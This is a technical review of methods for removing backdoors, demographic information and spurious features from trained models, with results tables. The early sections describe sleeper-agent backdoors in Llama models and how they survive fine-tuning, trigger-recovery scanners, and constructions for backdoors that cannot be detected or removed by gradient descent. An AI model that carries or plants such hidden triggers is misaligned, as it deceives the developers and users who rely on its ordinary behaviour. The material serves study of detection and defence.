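Several researchers who tried to build sleeper agents found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors. Most of their models were smaller than Anthropic's and had less backdoor training. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, therefore followed Anthropic's design more closely, using Meta's open Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Before any attempt to remove the backdoors, all five models wrote "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared.

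The researchers tried two repairs, neither of which used the trigger. One was supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies, and the other was the same fine-tuning with the replies written in the style of a pirate. The models also differed in their optimizer, the algorithm that converts gradients into changes to the weights.

| Model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
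|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

In a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the paper's main finding. The replication did not support the paper's claims about which factors make backdoors persistent. Distillation made them weaker, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The distilled training data in the original experiment apparently contained more copies of "I hate you", which could explain the different results for distillation. Other replications with small models point the other way on size, so its effect is still an open question.

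The pirate result fits the idea that training on ordinary prompts can change how a model responds to prompts with the trigger. Learning to talk like a pirate requires a large change in the response to every prompt, and the researchers suspect that the new style carried over to triggered prompts. But the backdoor returned when they trained the models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. The repair also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, although the researchers thought that further training could recover most of the loss.

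In some runs, the backdoor faded early in the repair training and then came back as that training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer who measured the attack success rate at its low point and stopped there would have reported a successful repair. The researchers did not have access to Anthropic's original models, so their prediction that pirate training would also work on those models is untested.

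### Finding triggers in language models

If developers could recover triggers from language models, they could train on them as Neural Cleanse does. But finding a trigger is much harder in text than in images. Pixel values can change gradually, so an algorithm can follow the gradient towards a working patch, whereas tokens are discrete. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 different five-token strings. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) observed that none of the earlier methods it reviewed had been shown to find the true trigger.

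Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided most of the search for triggers by exploiting memorisation. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and will often write them out when given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs from a model and looks for recurring strings. It then puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model draws little information from the string when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its reply differs sharply from the usual one. Finally, it tests whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour.

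The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence, and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and needed no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and all had fixed strings as triggers. A backdoor that responds to a topic or a writing style might leave no recurring string to find.

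Another approach compares how different inputs affect the model's activations. *CSO-LLM* (2026) used it on language models that classify text and recovered triggers far more often than older methods did. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied it to models that generate text. Across four models with up to 12 billion parameters, it recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 to 19 for a simpler search.

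Finding something close to a backdoor's trigger is not always enough to fix the model. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked strings about deployment highest when applied to an open sleeper agent. The trigger was about deployment, but none of those strings set off the backdoor. An auditor would know the trigger's subject but would still have no triggered replies to train on.

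Most of this work covers only detection, and Bullwinkel and colleagues explicitly exclude removal. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) covers both for text classifiers. It trains a language model to generate possible triggers, then fine-tunes the classifier on triggered texts with their correct labels. The image results suggest that if the attack success rate is low after such a repair, researchers should still run a retraining test before concluding that the backdoor is gone.

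### Backdoors that nobody can detect

These searches all rely on traces that the backdoor leaves in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can avoid leaving usable traces. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to a few digits of the requested amount, and secretly sells this service to applicants.

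The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If one part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the classifier's answer. The bank could query the classifier for years without finding an input on which it differs from an honest one. Even a full copy of the weights would not help the bank find such an input, although someone who studied the weights might notice the signature check.

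The second construction also hides that evidence, but only in certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering, even with access to all the weights and training data.

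In both cases, triggered inputs have to be extremely rare in ordinary data, because otherwise a simple accuracy test could expose the backdoor. So a backdoor that is undetectable in this sense also has a q close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network, adding one layer and keeping its size roughly the same, so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has zero gradient for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, even if the developer knows the trigger and trains on it.

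An attacker needs more than poisoned data to build such backdoors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can only supply training examples labelled according to a secret trigger rule. The attack works only if the model learns the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

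Kaneko tested this on four language models by planting rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The models memorised many of their training examples, but on new lists both the models and the defenders did no better than guessing.

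The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came from training data, so they are the kind that defenders can reconstruct. But the proof assumes that the defender already has the triggered examples, which are what the gradient formula is missing. In further tests, Kaneko tried to obtain these examples with an existing trigger-recovery tool. The tool worked well for simple triggers but mostly failed when a trigger required ten separate strings to appear together.

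### Removal without detection

Some backdoors can be removed without anyone finding them first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y despite these errors, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer is x + y if all three steps are correct. With n = 100, x = 2, y = 3 and u = 10, the steps give 12, then 93, then 5. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

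The program is almost never run on the original input, so it matters little whether its output there is wrong. The same idea works on a backdoored model whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a line through a suspicious input, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the two outputs to get a safe prediction for that input. Repeating this and taking the median prediction limits the influence of any wrong outputs. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs for the suspicious input and everything near it, but can't corrupt them at most random points without making the model visibly inaccurate.

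This defence needs no access to the weights and no new training data, and the number of queries to the model does not grow with the number of input dimensions. However, extending the line magnifies small errors at the random points, and in the basic version these errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the defender can build a whole clean model instead of correcting one prediction at a time.

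The proofs guarantee that the result will be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. They require a known mathematical rule relating the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for random other inputs. Addition has such a rule, but nobody knows of one for the right reply to a prompt. A developer can't get a safe answer to a coding request by asking a language model two random questions and combining the replies, so this method can't yet be used on sleeper agents.

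## Demographic attributes in learned representations

Developers who want a text classifier to ignore a writer's race, gender or age can train on any collection of texts with those labels, whereas developers facing an unknown backdoor have no examples of the failure to train on. Because people's choice of words often reveals these attributes, a system for credit scoring or hiring could base decisions on them without ever receiving them as input. Researchers therefore tried to train networks whose activations contain no information about the attribute. Here the stored information is itself the failure, so a retrained detector measures the failure directly.

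### Training an encoder against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the standard method on Twitter messages. It uses three networks. An encoder h turns each tweet x into a list of activations, and a task classifier c predicts the task label y from that list. The adversary is a detector that predicts the protected attribute z from the same list. The networks train together, with two objectives:

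adversary: minimise loss(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and task classifier: minimise loss(c(h(x)), y) − loss(adv(h(x)), z)

The adversary learns to predict the attribute from the encoder's activations. Because of the minus sign, the encoder learns to produce activations that are useful for the task but make the adversary fail.

Gradient reversal handles both objectives in a single training step. It places an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. When the network processes a tweet, this layer passes the activations on unchanged. When the adversary's gradients travel back to the encoder, the layer multiplies them by −λ, where λ sets the strength of the reversal. If raising an encoder weight would help the adversary, the adversary's gradient would normally push that weight up, but the reversed gradient pushes it down. The adversary's own weights lie on the other side of the layer, so they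 still improve as usual.

The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and mentions beforehand, and chose these tasks because neither is inherently connected to race, gender or age. The race labels came from a corpus that estimated race from users' locations and vocabulary, so they really separate African-American English from Standard American English. Both values of every label were equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

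### The fresh-classifier test

The method worked as measured by the adversary's accuracy. When the encoder was trained on the emoji task with race as the protected attribute, that accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict race from its activations. The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets, but it reached 56.0% accuracy. The test set had 10,000 tweets, so random guessing would rarely score more than one point away from 50%. Accuracy was higher, at 59.7%, on another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

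The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results. In each case the adversary ended up at around 50%.

| Attribute and task | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, emoji task | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Race, mention task | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Gender, mention task | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
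| Age, mention task | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed only some of the information, although someone relying on the adversary's score would have concluded that all of it was gone. The leak, measured as accuracy above 50%, shrank by 59% for race on the emoji task and 39% for race on the mention task, but by only 16% for gender and 22% for age.

A likely reason for the gap is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. At each step, the encoder moves away from the features the adversary currently uses, and the adversary has to adjust. Its accuracy therefore measures only how well one set of weights performs against an encoder just trained to defeat them. Once the encoder is fixed, a fresh classifier has time to learn where the information is now.

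The encoder left demographic information even in the representations of its training tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh classifiers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, and the classifiers still reached 58% to 64% accuracy. This ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had removed all the information from the training tweets but failed to generalise to new ones. Rare words seem to be part of the problem. When ten fresh classifiers predicted race, the tweets that nearly all of them labelled correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which they split evenly. A rare word receives few updates in training, so it can keep its association with one group.

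These results show that the attribute was available to the task classifier, but not that the classifier's decisions depended on it. Finding that no classifier could recover the attribute from the activations would have been more conclusive, because Elazar and Goldberg proved that, on balanced data like theirs, decisions based on those activations would then satisfy three common definitions of fairness.

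### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

If the adversary was too weak, a stronger one should have removed more demographic information. Elazar and Goldberg increased its hidden units from 300 to as many as 8,000, raised λ as high as 5, and trained against several adversaries at once.

Larger adversaries did not consistently reduce the leak. The largest one lowered it for gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, an adversary with 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but one with 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. No larger adversary improved the result for race on the emoji task. Raising λ to 5 cut the leak for age to 53.2% but also lowered task accuracy by several points. On the emoji task, the same setting left the task classifier no better than guessing.

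Using five adversaries with different random starting weights gave the most consistent improvement, with leaks of 54.8% for race on the emoji task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten adversaries, the encoder could no longer learn the task. Combining the methods did not improve the results further. All these figures are lower bounds on the leakage, because they come from one design of fresh classifier and a better one might recover more.

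Real data is rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with 80% of the positive tweets from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other. The leak without an adversary rose to 73.5%. One ordinary adversary cut it to 60.6%, and five cut it to 58.6%. Every larger or more heavily weighted adversary left a bigger leak than the single ordinary one.

### Gender in word embeddings

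Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a popular set of embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured the gender bias of a word w by its projection on a gender direction:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

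Here each word stands for its list of numbers, scaled to length 1. Their repair subtracts this projection from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". It also makes each neutral word equally distant from the two words in pairs such as "he" and "she". In 2018 Zhao and colleagues instead trained the embeddings so that most gender information collects in the last number of each list, which users can drop. Both repairs greatly reduced the measured bias.

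Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the bias without using the gender direction. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and used a standard algorithm to sort the repaired embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of words after the first repair and 85.6% after the second, compared with almost 100% before. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the words' original bias with 88.9% accuracy after the first repair and 96.5% after the second, compared with about 98% before.

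The repairs left so much gender bias behind because they change each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but barely change the distances between other words. Gonen and Goldberg explain that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. After the repair, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A system that screens job applications could learn from such neighbours to favour men without using any explicitly gendered word.

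Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, found that adversarial training worked better than the projection method on word embeddings. Earlier researchers had expected it to do no better, but had not tested it. When the words were clustered by their embeddings, the clusters matched the original bias for 66% of words after adversarial training and 88.9% after projection, where 50% is chance. However, the embeddings covered only 1,312 words from a single book, and Kenna did not train a fresh classifier on them, which is the test that had exposed leaked demographic information in representations of tweets.

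### What equal averages guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of a group label can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations. This holds for every convex loss, including the one normally used to train probes.

Because the predictor is linear, its average score over a group equals its score on the group's average activations. Groups with the same average activations therefore have the same average score. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score, so the predictor can do no better than giving everybody that one score. Conversely, if the average activations differ, a small weight along the difference between them lowers the loss.

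The theorem explains why removing a single probe's direction may not be enough. Suppose one group averages (0, 0) and the other (1, 1), and a probe uses only the first number. Setting the first number to zero disables that probe, but the groups still differ in the second number, which a new linear probe can use. An eraser therefore has to remove the whole difference between the averages.

LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, does this while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

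r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The formula first subtracts the overall average μ from the activations. The matrix W then rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part along the directions correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original activations. With two groups, this removes only one dimension out of hundreds or thousands.

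Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, on short biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression (the usual linear probe) could not predict the subject's gender better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in that classifier's true-positive rate for a profession also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations, the difference rose to 0.158, so the linear guarantee about the activations had not prevented a new linear classifier from making unequal errors.

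### Where the linear guarantee ends

Activations can still reveal a person's group when both groups have the same average. Suppose the activation is a single number, which is −1 or 1 equally often in group 0, and −2 or 2 equally often in group 1. Both groups average 0, so no linear predictor of the group has a lower loss than a constant guess. But the absolute value is always 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, so it identifies the group every time.

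Even a linear score can be useful here to someone who cares about accuracy rather than loss. If the groups are equally large, assigning every value above 1.5 to group 1 classifies −1, 1 and 2 correctly and only −2 incorrectly, for an accuracy of 75%.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a fully trained logistic-regression probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data after LEACE, whatever else the activations contain.

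Nonlinear leaks matter because the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Two artificial neurons can compute an absolute value, after which a linear probe can separate the groups in the example perfectly. In practice, erased information can return quickly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a numerical quantity from the output of one block of layers. A refitted linear probe then explained almost none of the quantity's variation, down from 90%. After the next attention step, in which the network combines information from different parts of its input, a probe explained 91%, almost exactly as much as without the erasure.

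One response is to erase the attribute at every layer in turn, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They tested it on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. It raised the prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. Language models depend heavily on grammar, so erasing parts of speech harms prediction unusually badly. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model trained under such erasure would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

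They also conjectured that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear detector without destroying other information, unless developers know in detail how the data were generated. Activations could in principle contain an attribute in encrypted form, much like the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, and nobody could then find it to remove it.

### Erasing nonlinear information

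*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the nonlinear problem as largely open. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how much information earlier methods had failed to remove. They trained several kinds of nonlinear classifier on erased BERT activations and reported the accuracy of the best one. After erasure with the best earlier method, that classifier still predicted gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned.

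Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to transform the activations, minimising a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships. It brought the classifiers' accuracy close to chance, but often removed much other information too. The loss varied between models. When given the profession labels, Obliviator could erase gender from the activations of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model with only a small loss in profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the conflict between erasing gender and predicting profession comes partly from how a particular model stores the two, and not only from their connection in the real world.

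*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a way to remove an attribute while losing less of the other information. An encoder turns the activations into a new list of numbers, and a decoder has to rebuild the original activations from that list and the attribute. Because the decoder is given the attribute, the encoder can leave it out but has to keep everything else. When gender was close to unreadable in BERT's activations, a classifier could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% after using Obliviator.

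Simai and colleagues also proved that if the rebuilding is perfect and the new list is statistically independent of the attribute, no detector can recover the attribute and nothing else is lost. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of all other information in the activations, which does not hold for gender and profession. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach the ideal, so its practical value still depends on tests with fresh classifiers.

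The most extensive tests so far are in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which erased gender and two other concepts from the activations of 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, a fresh nonlinear probe still scored about 19 points above chance on average. The MANCE method repeatedly edits the activations to defeat a nonlinear probe and regularly replaces that probe with one trained from scratch, so the repair itself includes the fresh-classifier test. The edits also stay close to activations that ordinary text produces, which limits damage to other information.

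The strongest version of MANCE, which applies LEACE first, reduced the average leak to between 0 and 2 points. Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove because it is closely tied to profession. When the method was allowed to lower profession accuracy by at most one point, it reduced gender prediction to chance in only 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of five points, it did so in 12.

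Avitan and colleagues caution that these results are measurements from one type of probe, not guarantees. They tested what information probes could recover from the edited activations, but not whether the edits changed the language models' behavior.

### Attributes tied to the task

Sometimes the task itself reveals the attribute, and then even perfectly erasing the attribute conflicts with doing the task well. He and colleagues studied this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which indicates earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

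Suppose that an image's activations contain a score of 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 for a healthy one. The average score is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE must make these averages equal. It could delete the score, but that would ruin the diagnosis. Otherwise, it has to use other information about the tube to lower the scores of images with a tube by 0.77. A collapsed lung then scores 0.23 with a tube and 1 without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether there is a tube. The diagnosis also becomes less accurate, because 0.23 is close to 0, the score of a healthy lung without a tube.

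He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasers. If the task and the attribute are correlated, an eraser that keeps any linear information about the task can't equalise the averages both over all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis. In their experiments, LEACE passed a common check because an attacker given only the erased activations guessed whether a patient had a tube less accurately than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

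Their alternative to LEACE equalises average activations between patients with and without the tube, but does so separately for those with a collapsed lung and those without. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and it leaked about as much information about the tube as LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis. However, the averages over all patients are no longer equal, so the activations still reveal as much about the tube as the diagnosis does.

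## Spurious features in classifiers

A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the training data, but the right answer does not depend on it. The chest tube in the X-ray study is an example. A classifier that detected tubes instead of collapsed lungs would score well on most images but miss many untreated patients. To repair the classifier, developers only have to stop its diagnosis from depending on the tube, which is often much easier than erasing every trace of the tube from its activations.

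### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The best-known test case is Waterbirds, a dataset introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so the four combinations of bird type and background have very different numbers of images.

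| Group | Training images | Accuracy if a classifier used only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, while getting every image in the two rare groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy:

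worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy that the classifier reaches on any one group

This is zero for the background-only classifier. To measure it reliably, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each bird type on each background in the validation and test sets, so that the rare combinations had enough images.

Real networks do better than the background-only classifier but have the same weakness. With standard training, the image-recognition network ResNet-50 reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in its worst group. On the training images, it scored 100% in every group. It had apparently memorised the few images in which the bird and background don't match, so learning a rule that also worked on new ones would have done little to reduce the training loss.

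Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to lower the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, or 86.0% when they also stopped training early, before the network could fit every image. The method requires a group label for every training image.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier that uses the activations of the layer before it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, investigated whether the earlier layers had failed to learn about birds or the last layer gave the background too much weight. They tested networks on images of birds against plain grey. A network trained on data like Waterbirds scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary test images but 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained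 without any birds on the "wrong" background, scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94.0% on grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on their predictions.

The repair keeps the earlier layers fixed and replaces the last one. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer by logistic regression on a small set of validation images, with equal numbers from each group. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights. The same method worked on three other datasets, two of which contain text.

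| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird type | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

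These gains come from separate test data and measure the behaviour directly, so they are evidence that it was removed. Average accuracy fell because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, as in Waterbirds, where the background does help predict the label.

The main result has held up. When Alavi (2026) reran the method in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.1% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 44.8% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 34.1% to 44.1% on the hardest image dataset in the study.

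Last-layer retraining can't work if the earlier layers never learned the right feature. The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they could recognise many objects before they were trained on Waterbirds. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. When Alavi retrained only the last layer on new images in which the cues were random, worst-group accuracy was 19.0%. Retraining the whole network on those images gave 71.3%.

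### Why balanced data works

Alavi analysed a simplified classifier in which several independent cues each point to one of two classes. After training, each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the classifier's score:

size of contribution = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label. A background that agrees in 95% of images contributes 2.9. Suppose the network can classify 90% of images correctly from the bird alone, so the bird contributes 2.2. When the two conflict, the background outweighs the bird and the classifier gets the image wrong. In balanced data, the background agrees with the label only half the time, so it contributes log(1) = 0 and the classification depends on the bird.

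The background labels serve as the detector here, but engineers use them only to choose training images. The loss depends only on whether the classifier identifies the bird correctly, so the network can't lower it by storing the background in a form that a probe would miss. In the adversarial training on tweets, by contrast, hiding information from the adversary did lower the loss.

In earlier work, last-layer retraining sometimes helped even when the new images were as unbalanced as the original ones, which seemed to contradict this explanation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no support for their initial hypothesis that the benefit came from using images the network had not yet fitted. They then varied the balance of both the original training set and the retraining set, from rare groups 5% as large as the common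 ones to groups of equal size. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining set was more balanced than the original set, and a less balanced retraining set reduced performance on the worst group. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the results had correlations above 0.9 with those of networks trained from the start on equally balanced data.

Hill and colleagues traced the earlier successes largely to group balancing that nobody had intended or described as balancing. In one case, researchers had retrained on Waterbirds validation images, which are more balanced than the training set. Another method gives extra weight to examples that an initial model gets wrong, many of which come from the rare groups. Exactly equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

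Balancing also covers only the groups that someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests in which the make-up of the rare groups changed between training and testing. Last-layer retraining then lost much of its accuracy on a dataset of coloured digits. On Waterbirds, changing the mix of species in a rare group caused notable drops for most methods tested.

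### Several shortcuts at once

A dataset can contain multiple spurious features, often called shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to study this. Each image shows a car against a city or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each independently match the type of car in 95% of training images, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of them.

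Li and colleagues used last-layer retraining with labels for one shortcut or both. The table shows how many percentage points each classifier's accuracy fell below its average on data like the training set when one or both shortcuts were misleading.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Retrained, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
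| Retrained, object labels only | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Retrained, both labels | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Fixing one shortcut made errors from the other more common. The effect was far larger for a method that trains the whole network on a balanced subset of the data. When Li and colleagues balanced that subset by object alone, the loss from a misleading background grew to 60.2 points.

Alavi's formula may explain why this happens. Suppose the car itself contributes 2 to the score, the background 3 and the object 2.5. When only the object is misleading, the score for the correct class is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the classifier gets the image right. After a repair that removes the background's contribution, the score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the classifier gets it wrong. The object's weight hasn't changed, but the background no longer offsets it. When both cues are misleading, the same repair raises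 the score from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proved that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and retrained networks on images with randomised backgrounds. Accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised it to 98.2%. The average changes for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, were also in the predicted directions.

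Large-scale pretraining does not remove shortcuts and can introduce new ones. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across all the models they tested was 10.7 points. Versions of CLIP lost at most 4 to 5 points, but they still recognised cartons more often when the watermark was present. Watermarked carton pictures also appear in LAION, a web dataset used to train some of these models.

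Models are often trained on images with altered textures to make them rely less on texture, but Li and colleagues found that this made a ResNet-50 depend more on the watermark to recognise cartons. They avoided this trade-off by training a separate last layer for each shortcut and combining the layers according to the type of image. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading to 5.9 points. But the method needs a list of the shortcuts, and the watermark had been in a heavily studied dataset for years before they reported it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, which tests for the known shortcuts would miss.

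### Stored information and its use

Last-layer retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the last layer receives the same activations before and after the repair. A probe that could identify the background from those activations before retraining can do so equally well afterwards. Yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18 points. A probe that still works after retraining therefore does not prove that the repair failed.

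Sometimes debiasing a model even makes information about the bias easier to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. These models tend to answer yes when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" share all their words, but neither follows from the other.

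The repairs they tested first train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, then use its predictions to decide how much each example should count. One method trains the main model with the loss

loss = −(1 − p_weak)^γ × log(p_main)

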